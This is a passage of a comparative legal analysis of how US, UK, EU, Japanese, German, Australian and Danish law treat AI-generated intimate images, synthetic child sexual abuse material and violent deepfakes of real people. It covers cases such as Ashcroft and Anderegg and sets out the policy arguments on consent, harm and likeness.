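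A ticked box confirming that the user has the depicted person's permission is weak evidence of consent, because the person ticking it may be the abuser. A provider could instead contact the depicted person directly, confirm their identity, compare a live image of them with the source photograph, and ask them to approve a description of the output. It could then keep a dated record linking the approval to that output. These steps would still not detect a partner making threats out of view.

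Such checks also create a privacy problem, because a database linking faces and identity documents to records of people's sexual images would attract blackmailers. A provider can reduce this danger by deleting the identity documents after checking them and keeping only what it needs to show consent.

Semenzin argues that the person who makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims do not have to prove its absence after the image has spread. The EU recital moves some of that burden to providers of systems intended for intimate material. In an English prosecution, the prosecutor still has to prove both that the person depicted did not consent and that the accused had no reasonable belief in consent. Making the accused prove consent in a criminal trial would risk convicting people who had permission but no record of it, so requiring providers to keep records is the safer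 reform.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted to go further and make consent mandatory for any app that produces content showing real people, except for art and satire. This would catch abuse before anyone had to decide whether an image was intimate, but it would also require permission for many harmless edits of group photographs.

The EU applies the same standard to try-on and medical software, with no general exemption for shops or hospitals. A try-on app that shows a shopper in an opaque swimsuit exposes no intimate parts, so the ban does not apply. An app that shows the shopper's breasts through sheer lingerie needs the shopper's explicit consent. Medical simulations and mammograms that expose intimate parts likewise need the patient's consent. Recital 12 makes an exception for medical professionals who are diagnosing or treating someone unable to consent, for instance in an emergency.

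Under the English rule on underwear, a man who uses a try-on app to make a picture of a colleague in opaque underwear may commit the creation offence, although the EU ban does not cover that picture.

### Harm and purpose

The EU ban applies to deployers only if they use the system for the purpose of generating or manipulating the prohibited material, but their reason for wanting it is irrelevant, even if they mean no harm. English law also starts from consent, whereas the American offence requires intended or actual harm.

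Before 2023, prosecutors in England had to prove that a person who shared an intimate image intended to cause distress. The barristers' chambers 5KBW reports that people considered this requirement an important reason for low prosecution rates. The basic offence in section 66B now requires only that the person shared the image intentionally, without consent and without reasonably believing there was consent.

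Motive still matters in two more serious offences in the same section. One covers sharing with the intention of causing "alarm, distress or humiliation", and the other covers sharing for someone's sexual gratification. The UK Parliament left the words about reasonable belief out of the first, so someone who intended to humiliate a person who did not consent cannot rely on a mistaken belief in consent.

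The Crime and Policing Act uses the same structure for a new offence of taking intimate photographs, which was also not yet in force in July. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison, and the versions that require a harmful or sexual purpose carry up to two years. If the prosecution fails to prove the purpose, the court can still convict the defendant of the basic offence. The English offence of creating a synthetic image has only the basic version.

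How this affects proof depends on the facts. If a man posts a fake nude of his former wife with the message "now everyone will see what you are", his words are evidence of intent. If a stranger posts a fake of the same woman on a fan forum, saying he admires her, an American prosecutor may have to rely on actual harm. The woman might have to describe her distress in court, or find an employer to testify that her career was damaged. If she never learns of the post, the prosecutor may have little evidence of either harm. Under a consent-based offence, all three cases depend on whether she agreed and what the accused believed.

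Supporters of a harm requirement can argue that prison is too severe for someone who acted thoughtlessly and hurt nobody. In the United States, the requirement also makes a law easier to defend against a constitutional challenge, because it narrows the offence and courts closely examine laws that punish speech for its content.

The case for relying on consent is that using someone's sexual likeness without permission is wrong in itself. People also make and share these images for money, for status or as a joke, and they have a ready defence if the law requires malice. The English experience supports this, though 5KBW reports only an opinion about what caused the low rates. That experience is weaker evidence against the American rule, which can be met by proving actual harm instead of intent.

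Consent is clearly the more workable basis for an offence of creating an image, because victims often do not know that the image exists. The choice is closer for publishing one. A legislature can reserve long sentences for malicious publishers by having a basic offence and an aggravated one, as England does, without making every victim prove an injury.

### Public concern and commercial material

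For images of adults, the American offence also requires the prosecutor to prove that "what is depicted" is not a matter of public concern and that the person did not voluntarily expose it in a public or commercial setting.

The Congressional Research Service links the first limit to constitutional free speech protections. The Supreme Court has described matters of public concern as those relating to "any matter of political, social, or other concern to the community", or subjects of legitimate news interest. A fake nude of a senator does not obviously qualify just because the senator is a public figure, since the invented nudity gives voters no information. A news report that reproduces part of the fake to expose a smear campaign more plausibly qualifies. Blurring the image would be safer and would rarely weaken the report.

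The second limit is easy to apply to real images. If an actor performed nude in a commercially released film, republishing the scene is outside this offence. With a forgery, an adult performer's earlier work should not deprive her of protection, because the Act refers to "what is depicted" and the fake depicts a scene she never performed. A defendant might argue that the fake reveals nothing because she has already exposed her body commercially. That argument is even weaker for a face swap that uses a performer's body, because the person whose face is shown has exposed nothing.

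English law has a comparable exemption for sharing real images, in section 66C. It depends partly on where the photograph was taken and whether the person could expect privacy there. A wholly synthetic picture was not taken anywhere, so a drafter who extends such a rule to AI images should state whether the test applies to the source photograph or the invented scene.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also has exceptions for good-faith disclosure to law enforcement and for legitimate medical, scientific or educational purposes. People may publish intimate images of themselves, including synthetic ones.

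## Deciding whether an image counts as child sexual abuse material

Consent decides many cases about images of adults, but it has almost no role when an image shows a child, defined in all the laws discussed here as someone under 18. It is difficult to decide what counts as showing a child, and the laws differ. Some require a real child, others require only that the picture look like a photograph of one, and a few also cover drawings of children who never existed.

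### Laws that require a real child

Japan's 1999 statute on child prostitution and child pornography defines a child as a person under 18, and the country's Supreme Court held in 2020 that this excludes depictions of children who do not exist. The defendant still lost because he had made his computer graphics from old photographs of a real girl. It did not matter that she had grown up by the time he made them. The ruling gives less guidance on face swaps, where the face may be the only part of the image that shows a child.

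American federal law also depends largely on whether a real child is involved. The official text of 18 U.S.C. 2256(8), on govinfo, still uses the older term "child pornography". The definition has three parts, which CustomsMobile, an unofficial copy of the US Code, sets out in full:

- Part (A) covers images whose production involved a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct.
- Part (B) covers a computer image that "is, or is indistinguishable from," an image of a minor doing so.
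- Part (C) covers an image that someone "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be doing so.

Edited photographs and face swaps fall under part (C). The minor must be recognisable as an actual person, but the prosecutor does not have to prove the minor's identity. Section 2252A makes it a separate offence to distribute such an "adapted or modified depiction", or to produce one with intent to distribute it.

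Part (B) seems to cover wholly synthetic images, since "indistinguishable" means that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the image shows an actual minor. But once the prosecutor shows that an image meets this test, section 2252A gives the accused a defence if they can show that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. This defence is not available for images under part (C).

### Why the United States protects some synthetic images

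In 1996, Congress broadened the definition through the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which covered any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

The Court reasoned from *New York v. Ferber* (1982), in which it had let states ban the sale of CSAM even when the material was not legally obscene. *Ferber* relied on how the material was made. Production involved abusing a child, the images permanently recorded that abuse, and the profits encouraged more of it. None of this applied to a picture made without a child. The government also argued that such pictures harm children indirectly, but the Court found the connection too remote.

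*Ashcroft* did not decide whether Congress may ban edited images of real children, but the Court said that these images "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the material in *Ferber*. It also said that making defendants prove their images are lawful would raise serious constitutional difficulties, which leaves some doubt about how far prosecutors can rely on part (B).

### The obscenity route

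The First Amendment does not protect the public circulation of obscene material, whoever it depicts. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and, taken as a whole, appeals to a prurient interest by community standards and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Congress used this exception in 2003. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code prohibits producing, distributing, receiving or possessing an obscene "visual depiction of any kind", including a cartoon, of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a 2025 appeal decision reproduced by Counsel Stack, the defendant had received anime images and argued that the law could not apply because they showed no real children. The Eighth Circuit rejected the argument because the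 statute was limited to obscene images.

An obscenity test is less predictable than a definition based on a real child. Two juries applying their own communities' standards can disagree about the same picture, and an image with serious artistic value is lawful even if most people find it repellent.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), after police found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, the Supreme Court held that states may regulate obscenity broadly but may not punish people merely for keeping it at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court refused to apply *Stanley* to CSAM showing real children, because Ohio was protecting the victims rather than trying to control the viewer's mind. Neither decision dealt with an obscene image of an invented child.

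### *United States v. Anderegg*

In the Seventh Circuit case *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government says Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated CSAM. Investigators traced the account to Anderegg, a software engineer, and allege that he made the images on his laptop with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene depictions of minors, and with transferring them to a minor under 16. They conceded that the images do not depict an actual child and cannot be linked to one.

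The district court dismissed the possession charge under *Stanley* and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal.

The full opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), first rejects two attempts to distinguish *Stanley*. Prosecutors argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce applied because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines. The judges answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the charge still punished Anderegg for what he kept at home. Prosecutors also argued that *Stanley* concerned only pornography showing adults. The judges replied that *Stanley*'s reasoning depended on where the material was kept, not on what it showed.

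The remaining question was whether an exception like the one in *Osborne* applied. The government argued that banning possession would protect real children, but the court found that *Ashcroft* had already rejected each of its arguments. The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to current technology, but said they had to follow it.

The court held the statute unconstitutional only as applied to Anderegg's possession at home, and the ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The decision mostly protects keeping such an image, because people who download one can still face a charge of receiving it, as Seaton did, and those who generate one can face a charge of producing it. The Independent reported that Anderegg had claimed a right to produce obscene material at home as well as to possess it, but the appeal did not concern the production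 charge.

In a separate opinion, two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Calvert (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

The constitutional limits also apply to the states, several of which have widened their laws. In January 2025, California extended its child pornography statutes to material that is digitally altered or generated with AI. Texas made it an offence in 2025 to possess obscene material that appears to depict a child, whether the image shows an actual child, is a cartoon or comes from AI software. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) suggests that *Anderegg* could lead to a constitutional test of the Texas law. Courts in Texas are bound by *Stanley*, though not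 by the Seventh Circuit's ruling. A state law that covered lifelike images of invented children without requiring obscenity would conflict with *Ashcroft*.

### Laws that require only the appearance of a child

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 treats pseudo-photographs like photographs. The image must appear to be a photograph, show a child and be "indecent", which the Act leaves juries to judge by recognised standards of propriety. Indecency is easier to prove than American obscenity, and artistic merit is not a defence. Possession is a separate offence, even at home, so keeping lifelike images such as those described in *Anderegg* would be unlawful in England. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence covering tools made to generate such images.

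Since 2008 the 1978 Act has also covered tracings and other images derived from a photograph or pseudo-photograph. If someone uses style transfer to turn an indecent photograph of a child into a drawing, the Act still covers the drawing.

The European definition is in Article 2(c) of Directive 2011/93/EU, which requires member states to have criminal laws on the subject. The AI Act's new ban borrows it, so it also determines which AI systems are prohibited. The text, which EU Monitor reproduces alongside a proposal to amend it, covers:

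- material that visually depicts a child engaged in "real or simulated sexually explicit conduct";
- depictions of a child's sexual organs "for primarily sexual purposes";
- equivalent material showing "any person appearing to be a child";
- "realistic images" of a child engaged in such conduct, or of a child's sexual organs for those purposes.

AI output fits most naturally in the last category. The directive does not define "realistic". The term clearly covers a photorealistic picture and excludes a flat cartoon, but it may or may not cover a detailed three-dimensional rendering.

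Article 5 of the directive lets member states exempt two kinds of material. The first is material showing a person who looked like a child but was an adult when depicted. The second is realistic images that the producer makes and keeps solely for private use, if there is no risk of dissemination and the producer did not use real abuse material to make them. AI makes this last condition hard to apply. If a model's developer trained it on a dataset containing abuse images, a prosecutor could argue that everyone who generates a picture with it has used those images, even though the user may have no way of knowing they were in the dataset. A member state that keeps the exemption should say whether training data counts as material used to make the image.

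The EU is replacing the directive. In 2025 the Parliament asked for a definition that included pseudo-photographs and applied "regardless of the method of creation or manipulation", according to European Parliament records. It also wanted to add the words "reproductions and representations" because, according to its draft, the existing definition did not fully cover virtual-reality settings that use avatars and devices simulating touch (European Parliament, 2025). On 22 June 2026, the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announced that negotiators had agreed on a new directive with updated definitions. The Parliament and the Council must both formally adopt such a deal before it takes effect, and member states then need time to change their own laws. EU recasts normally provide that references to the old directive count as references to the new one, so a wider definition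 would probably widen the AI Act's ban as well.

For images of teenagers, the child sexual abuse directive overlaps with the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, which covers sharing manipulated intimate images without consent. Rigotti et al. (2025), in *Overlapping offences, divergent logics*, point out that the 2024 directive expressly protects girls too. If a classmate circulates a fake nude of a 16-year-old, both directives may apply. The child abuse offence is usually simpler to prove because the prosecutor doesn't have to deal with consent.

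### Laws that extend to drawings

Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 created a wider category, "prohibited images", in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It excludes photographs and pseudo-photographs, which the older law covers, and so applies to drawings, cartoons and computer graphics that don't look like photographs, even if the child is imaginary. Because the category is so wide, its content test is stricter than the indecency test. The image must be pornographic, must be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character", and must either focus on a child's genitals or anal region or portray one of a list of sexual acts. The offence covers only possession and carries a maximum of three years in prison, compared with five for possessing an indecent pseudo-photograph.

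Canada's definition also covers imaginary children. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law but made an exception for material that people create alone and keep strictly for their own use. It covers a picture that someone draws or generates privately but not one made by another person, whereas *Stanley* protects the person who keeps the picture, whoever made it. English law has no equivalent of either protection.

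The table applies these definitions to four outputs, each assumed to be sexual in the sense the law requires. The entries are interpretations of the wording, except where a court has ruled.

| Output | United States (federal) | England and Wales | EU (2011 directive) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photograph of a real child | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if it depicts the child's body; less certain if only the face is real |
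| Lifelike image of an invented child | Covered if obscene, but *Anderegg* protects possession at home | Covered | Covered, though states may exempt some private material | Not covered |
| Cartoon of an invented child | Covered if obscene, with the same doubt about possession at home | Possession covered if it meets the "prohibited image" test | Usually not covered | Not covered |
| Lifelike synthetic image of a real adult who looks under 18 | Uncertain, and only if obscene | Covered if the predominant impression is of a child | Covered, unless the state exempts it | Not covered |

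### Judging age when nobody was photographed

When a photograph shows a real person, a court can find out how old that person was. In a 2010 federal case in Puerto Rico, a paediatrician testified that the performer in a film was under age, but the prosecution failed after the performer came to court with proof that she had been an adult. A synthetic figure has no actual age, so a court has to decide how old it looks.

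English law again relies on the impression the image conveys. The 1978 Act treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if that is the predominant impression, even when some physical characteristics are an adult's. The 2009 Act applies almost the same test to prohibited images. A caption stating that the figure is 19 should therefore make little difference, since anyone can add such a caption to any image.

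Section 1466A has no such test. It requires that the image "depicts a minor", and a jury decides whether it does. Evidence from outside the image can help. In *Anderegg*, the government relies partly on the prompts, which it says were worded to produce minors and exclude adults. Prompts are better evidence of what the user wanted than of what the generator produced, because the figure in the image can look older or younger than the user asked for.

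Generated figures can also combine signs of different ages. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* suggests that generators may reproduce the physical characteristics of early puberty less convincingly. Viewers will disagree most about figures in their late teens, where the legal boundary lies.

Mistakes are most likely to harm adults who look young. Suppose a 23-year-old woman uses an AI tool to make a nude picture of herself and it gives her a younger face. For an ordinary photograph, her passport would be enough to prove that it wasn't CSAM, but under the English test for pseudo-photographs her real age isn't decisive, so she could be in possession of CSAM. If a former partner made the picture to humiliate her, the same rule would expose him to a much heavier sentence, but it would also create a legal risk for a friend who saved a copy as evidence.

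A fake image that makes a real 17-year-old look 25 may not meet the English test for CSAM, in which case only the adult offence would apply. Part (C) of the American definition covers such an image because the person is an identifiable minor.

A drafter can reduce both errors by covering an image if the person depicted is a child or the figure looks like one, and adding a defence where the person is a real adult who consented. The EU's optional exemption for adults who look young is a starting point, though it does not mention consent. Providers cannot check ages as easily, so they have good reason to refuse sexual output whenever the figure could pass for a child. This will deny some young-looking adults lawful pictures of themselves, but that is a small loss compared with generating sexual images of children.

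### Whether a wholly synthetic image harms a child

The argument against banning such images is that no child took part in making them. On this view, a ban punishes people for private fantasies, however repugnant, which *Stanley* protects. The argument doesn't apply to images based on a real child, and many are. The AI videos that the IWF found in 2025 often included "real and recognisable child victims", according to its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026).

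One reply is that these images are not made "in a vacuum", because the models learned from existing pictures. The child-protection group PACT argues this in *Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026), its response to *Anderegg*. The separate opinion in *Anderegg* cites research that found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset. It adds that demand for synthetic images might increase demand for real abuse images to train on, which would bring the case closer to *Osborne*.

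The first point is well supported, at least for models trained on such a dataset, and a survivor has good reason to object to that use of the images. The second is possible, but the judges said they lacked the evidence to assess it. Both depend on the model's history, which is rarely visible in the output, so they are better reasons for controlling training data than for defining which images are illegal.

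Another reply is that lifelike fakes make it harder to find real victims. Investigators may spend time looking for a child who does not exist, and offenders may disguise real abuse as AI output. The US clearing house for abuse reports, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, already received roughly 36.2 million of them in 2023, according to NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026). In *Ashcroft* the Supreme Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. But Justice Thomas wrote separately that the answer might change if technology made it impossible to prove that a child was real. That point is much closer now, since IWF analysts no longer see the overly polished look that used to give AI images away.

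This reply is the most persuasive, though it is stronger for images in circulation than for those on one person's computer. A file that is never shared takes up investigators' time only if they have some other reason to search. The reply also doesn't support a ban on cartoons, because nobody will mistake a cartoon for evidence of abuse.

The case against cartoons depends mainly on normalisation, the idea that viewing such material makes people more likely to abuse children. The evidence for this is weak. The judges in *Anderegg* reviewed some of the research themselves and called the results inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had also engaged in aggravating conduct, before or at the same time. That figure covers only people caught with illegal images, and it cannot show that the images caused the conduct. The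 Commission reported in 2012 that most research did not find that viewing CSAM, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sex offences.

Offenders can use synthetic images to groom children, as the government also argued in *Anderegg*, but a law can punish showing the images to a child without banning possession. Anderegg still faces a charge of that kind.

Finally, the government said that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images. In 2002 the Supreme Court found this implausible, because if synthetic images were a perfect substitute, few people would risk prison to make real ones. The IWF's finding that offenders use AI to make new material of real, recognisable victims weakens the Court's reasoning, but it does not show how much real abuse would have taken place without AI.

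Outside the United States, a legislature can reasonably ban lifelike images of invented children because they make real victims harder to identify. It doesn't have to prove that the images turn viewers into abusers. A ban on drawings has to rely on weaker evidence or on a moral judgment about the content, so a stricter content test, like the English one, is a sensible limit.

### How much AI-generated material there is

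In 2025, the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). In January 2026 it put the number of videos at 3,440, compared with 13 the year before, and placed 65% of them in Category A, the UK's most severe category. According to an announcement listed on the IWF's page *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, analysts found more AI-generated images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

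These figures are easy to misread because the IWF counts different things. Its 2025 annual report separates reports, web addresses, images, videos and data about children (IWF, 2026), and one web address can hold many files. For the first half of 2025, The Japan Times reported 210 webpages with AI-generated material, five times the 42 reported a year earlier. The number of videos on such pages rose more than 600-fold, from two to 1,286.

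The IWF applies UK law, so its totals include lifelike images of invented children that might not be CSAM under American federal law. The totals also cover only material its analysts found and assessed. Investigators reportedly found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on Anderegg's devices alone, many of them depicting child sexual abuse, so the annual total is a poor measure of how much material people make and keep in private.

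In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, received 420 reports from children about sexual images they believed someone had faked, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). It received 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may come from ordinary photo editing, and a child may not know which software someone used.

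## Deciding whether violent imagery and other fakes of real people are covered

Laws on violent imagery depend mainly on the act a picture shows, and they usually apply even if the person in it does not exist. The United Kingdom has several offences of this kind for violent pornography. Laws on violence without sexual content have wider gaps, and possibly none of them covers a lifelike fake of a real person being killed.

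### Extreme pornography in the United Kingdom

Section 63 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* makes it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess an "extreme pornographic image". A prosecutor has to prove four things about the image:

- It is pornographic, which means that one must reasonably assume someone produced it solely or principally for sexual arousal.
- It is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene.
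- It portrays a listed act "in an explicit and realistic way". The list consists of acts that threaten life, acts likely to cause serious injury to the anus, breasts or genitals, sexual interference with a corpse, sex with an animal, and non-consensual penetration.
- A reasonable person looking at it would think that the people or animals were real.

The Act defines an image as one "produced by any means", so it covers AI output without amendment. Unlike the offences on intimate images, it does not require an identifiable person, so a photorealistic scene between two invented adults can qualify, but a drawing cannot. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Extreme Pornography* (2019), the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, adds that artistic representations are unlikely to qualify even if pornographic and obscene.

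The government originally gave two reasons for the offence. It wanted to protect the people who take part in making such material, and to protect society, especially children, from material that may encourage an interest in violent sexual activity. Only the second applies to an image of a scene that nobody acted out.

The difference may affect charging decisions. For images of serious injury, the CPS says that prosecution is generally not in the public interest without an aggravating factor, such as exploitation of those depicted, wide circulation or a large number of images. A wholly synthetic image exploits no performer, so prosecution would probably depend on how widely the images circulated or how many there were, and image generators make it easy to produce a large number.

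A person who directly participated in the portrayed act has a defence if the act involved no non-consensual harm, unless the image shows sex with an animal. A couple who film themselves acting out a violent scene can therefore keep the recording, but someone who generates a similar scene with invented people cannot use this defence because nobody participated. This difference makes no sense if the aim is to protect performers, but it is easier to defend if the aim is to limit what people watch, with an exception for couples' private lives.

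### The pornography offences added in 2026

The Ministry of Justice's guidance on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists three further kinds of pornography that it has been an offence to possess or publish in England and Wales since 6 November 2026. The image must explicitly and realistically depict:

- strangulation or suffocation;
- penetrative sex between people who seem, to a reasonable person, to be close relatives or to be playing close relatives (some step and foster relationships also count, but only if one of the two is under 18 or playing someone under 18);
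- sexual activity involving two or more people, if a reasonable person would take any of them to be under 16 or to be playing someone of that age.

According to the guidance, strangulation generally means applying pressure to another person's neck, and suffocation generally means depriving a person of air in a way that affects their ability to breathe. The Act defines neither word, so courts will decide in each case. The strangulation offence, section 67A, does not require a threat to life or an obscene image, so it covers scenes that section 63 leaves out.

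None of the three offences requires the act to have really taken place. According to Parallel Parliament, when the government introduced the strangulation offence, a minister told the House of Lords that the act could be posed or the image AI-generated, provided the people look real to a reasonable person.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* treats captions inconsistently. For the offences on strangulation and on relatives, a reasonable person decides whether the people are real by looking at the image. For the offence on people under 16, the reasonable person also considers "any sound or information associated with the image". A caption stating that the figures are computer-generated could therefore help a defendant charged with the under-16 offence but not with the other two. This looks like a drafting accident, since accompanying information is most obviously useful for showing what age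 the people are pretending to be. The inconsistency matters little when a lifelike figure looks like a child, because the law on pseudo-photographs applies anyway.

A label inside the picture is harder to ignore and raises the same dispute as it does under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The minister's statement that the people must "look real" favours the prosecution, and English courts can sometimes consult ministers' statements when a statute is ambiguous.

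| Offence | Image that nobody acted out | Maximum sentence for possession | Maximum sentence for publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme pornography (section 63) | Covered if the people or animals seem real | 3 years, or 2 for images of corpses or animals | Prosecuted under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, 5 years |
| Strangulation or suffocation (section 67A) | Covered if the people seem real | 2 years | 5 years |
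| Sex between relatives (section 67E) | Covered if the people seem real | 2 years | 5 years |
| Person under 16, real or pretended (section 67H) | Covered if the people seem real, taking captions into account | 3 years | 5 years |

The argument for the strangulation offence is that viewers imitate what they see. The minister said that pornography depicting strangulation is making the practice more common in real life. Baroness Bertin, whose review recommended the ban, told the Lords that 40% of young women report being strangled during sex. That figure shows that the practice is common, but not that pornography caused it. If viewers do imitate such pornography, the argument also applies to AI images, because a viewer who believes the scene is real is equally likely to imitate it.

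### Violence without sexual content

In the United States, the First Amendment leaves little room for bans on violent images. Congress once prohibited commercial depictions of animal cruelty to stop "crush videos", in which women slowly crush animals to death. *United States v. Stevens*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, quotes the statute as applying whenever "a living animal is intentionally maimed, mutilated, tortured, wounded, or killed". Prosecutors used the law against Robert Stevens, who sold videos of pit bulls fighting.

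The Supreme Court struck down the ban by eight votes to one in April 2010, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Stevens*. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Court found the statute substantially overbroad, meaning it prohibited too much lawful speech along with its target. The Court also refused to create a new category of unprotected speech.

*Stevens* concerned recordings of real animals. The government would have even less justification for banning a synthetic dogfight, which injures no animal. Later in 2010, Congress replaced the statute with a narrower one on obscene crush videos. The new statute applies only to depictions of "actual conduct", so it excludes AI-generated videos. Obscenity law allows some bans on sexual images of invented children but can't justify bans on purely violent images, because the Supreme Court held in a 2011 case about violent video games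 that obscenity covers only sexual material.

German law is much broader. Section 131 of the German Criminal Code, in the English translation on the legal database juris, covers content describing "cruel or otherwise inhuman acts of violence against humans or humanoid beings". The content must glorify or downplay the violence, or present its cruelty in a way that violates human dignity. Disseminating it carries up to one year in prison. Making or keeping it is an offence only if the person means to disseminate it or help someone else do so. Reports on current or historical events are exempt.

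Violent imagery can be covered even if the violence never happened. In BGH (1999), Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered comics in which a humanoid robot and a fantasy figure, among others, attacked people with extreme brutality. A lower court had acquitted the distributors because any reader could see that the stories were unreal. The Federal Court overturned that part of the acquittal. It reasoned that the law is meant to prevent depictions that encourage aggression, and that invented violence may also encourage it. The court sent the case back for a closer assessment of what the comics conveyed, without finding them illegal.

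If a comic can fall under section 131, so can a lifelike AI video. The BGH also required cruelty to be the essential content and meaning of the depiction. That requirement probably excludes most war films and thrillers, and it would exclude many AI videos in which violence is brief or incidental.

Article 135 of the Swiss Criminal Code goes further by covering extreme violence against animals and punishing some possession as well as distribution. The text in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) refers to recordings "or other products" in which such violence is "portrayed". That wording seems broad enough to include a synthetic video, though there is an exception for material with reasonable cultural or scientific grounds.

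Australia's law on "abhorrent violent material" covers only recordings or streams of real crimes. Parliament passed it three weeks after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act 2019* (2019), the material must show a terrorist act, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape or kidnapping, and the perpetrators or their accomplices must have produced it. Reasonable people must also regard it as offensive. A company that fails to remove such material quickly can be fined 10% of its annual turnover or more. The law provides defences for journalism in the public interest and for artistic works made in good faith.

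A video of a wholly synthetic murder is outside this definition because it records no conduct. But the Act makes it "immaterial whether the material has been altered", so a killer's own video remains covered if someone swaps the victim's face. The Australian government's 2024 bill on sexual deepfakes, by contrast, expressly covered material created or altered with technology, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *Australian Government targets sexually explicit deepfakes*.

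A platform may remove a synthetic video of a killing anyway, because its staff may be unable to tell it from a real one. The company can be liable if it was reckless about whether the material was genuine abhorrent violent material.

### A fake video of a named person being killed

Suppose someone posts a lifelike AI video of a local councillor being shot. The councillor is alive, the video contains nothing sexual, and the person posts it once, without a message.

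The laws on intimate images and Australia's 2019 Act do not apply to the video. Germany's Section 131 could apply if the video dwells on the cruelty and glorifies it, but a brief, bloodless shooting probably would not qualify. South Australia's 2025 law on simulated people might also apply, because it covers humiliating and degrading depictions as well as invasive ones, and a prosecutor could argue that a simulated killing is degrading.

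Violent imagery of a real person may also fall under the law on threats. In England, it is an offence to threaten to kill someone, intending them to fear that the threat is real. In the United States, under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Counterman v. Colorado*, the speaker must at least have consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the communication as threatening violence. Section 126 of the German code covers threats of murder made in a manner likely to disturb the public peace.

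All of these rules fit a video that someone sends to the councillor with the words "you're next". They fit the video less well without those words, because it depicts a killing without necessarily being a threat to commit one. The person who posted it can say it was a joke or a political comment.

Harassment usually requires repetition. An English prosecutor must prove a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two occasions, so one upload is not enough. A newer offence in the Online Safety Act 2023 may fit better. It prohibits sending information the sender knows to be false, without reasonable excuse, with the intent to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience. Someone who sends the video to the councillor's children as genuine footage would probably commit this offence, but someone who openly presents it as a fake probably would not.

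Defamation law is a poor fit because it protects reputation, and viewers who believe the councillor was shot will not normally think worse of the councillor. It could fit better if the video also showed the councillor confessing to a crime.

In the EU and the UK, data protection law treats an image of an identifiable living person as personal data, even if what it shows is false. The councillor could ask the person who posted the video, or the platform, to erase it. But there are exemptions for journalism and art, and an anonymous user is hard to pursue. JUN Legal (2025), a German law firm's policy paper, concludes that the German offences on insult, copyright and data protection each cover only part of the problem. Civil claims can still work, and the paper cites a March 2025 decision in which a Frankfurt court required Meta to delete a deepfake video made to look like an advertisement.

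Most of these rules depend on facts outside the video, such as an accompanying message, a second upload or the intended audience. A content moderator who has only the file often cannot tell whether posting it was illegal.

### Laws that protect a person's likeness

A likeness law defines the prohibited output by the person it imitates, so it treats a fake of a councillor being shot the same as a fake of a councillor singing.

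Denmark's government has proposed such a law as an amendment to its Copyright Act. The new section 73a would require a person's consent before anyone makes realistic, digitally generated imitations of their personal, physical characteristics available to the public. A separate section 65a would protect artists' performances until 50 years after the artist's death, according to *A new sense of self*, an article by the intellectual property firm Dennemeyer. *Owning the Self*, an analysis by the law firm Schjødt, explains that people depicted could demand removal and compensation without proving damage to their reputation. The councillor could therefore act against the video without proving a threat or an intention to cause harm.

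Irish Legal News' *Denmark responds to deepfake era with copyright protection for faces and voices* reports that the Danish model would make exceptions for parody and satire, but does not mention one for news. A broadcaster reporting on the councillor's video would need a news exception to show an excerpt, so a drafter who copies the Danish model should include one expressly.

Under the proposal, large platforms would only have to block the material within Denmark, so it could remain available elsewhere (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

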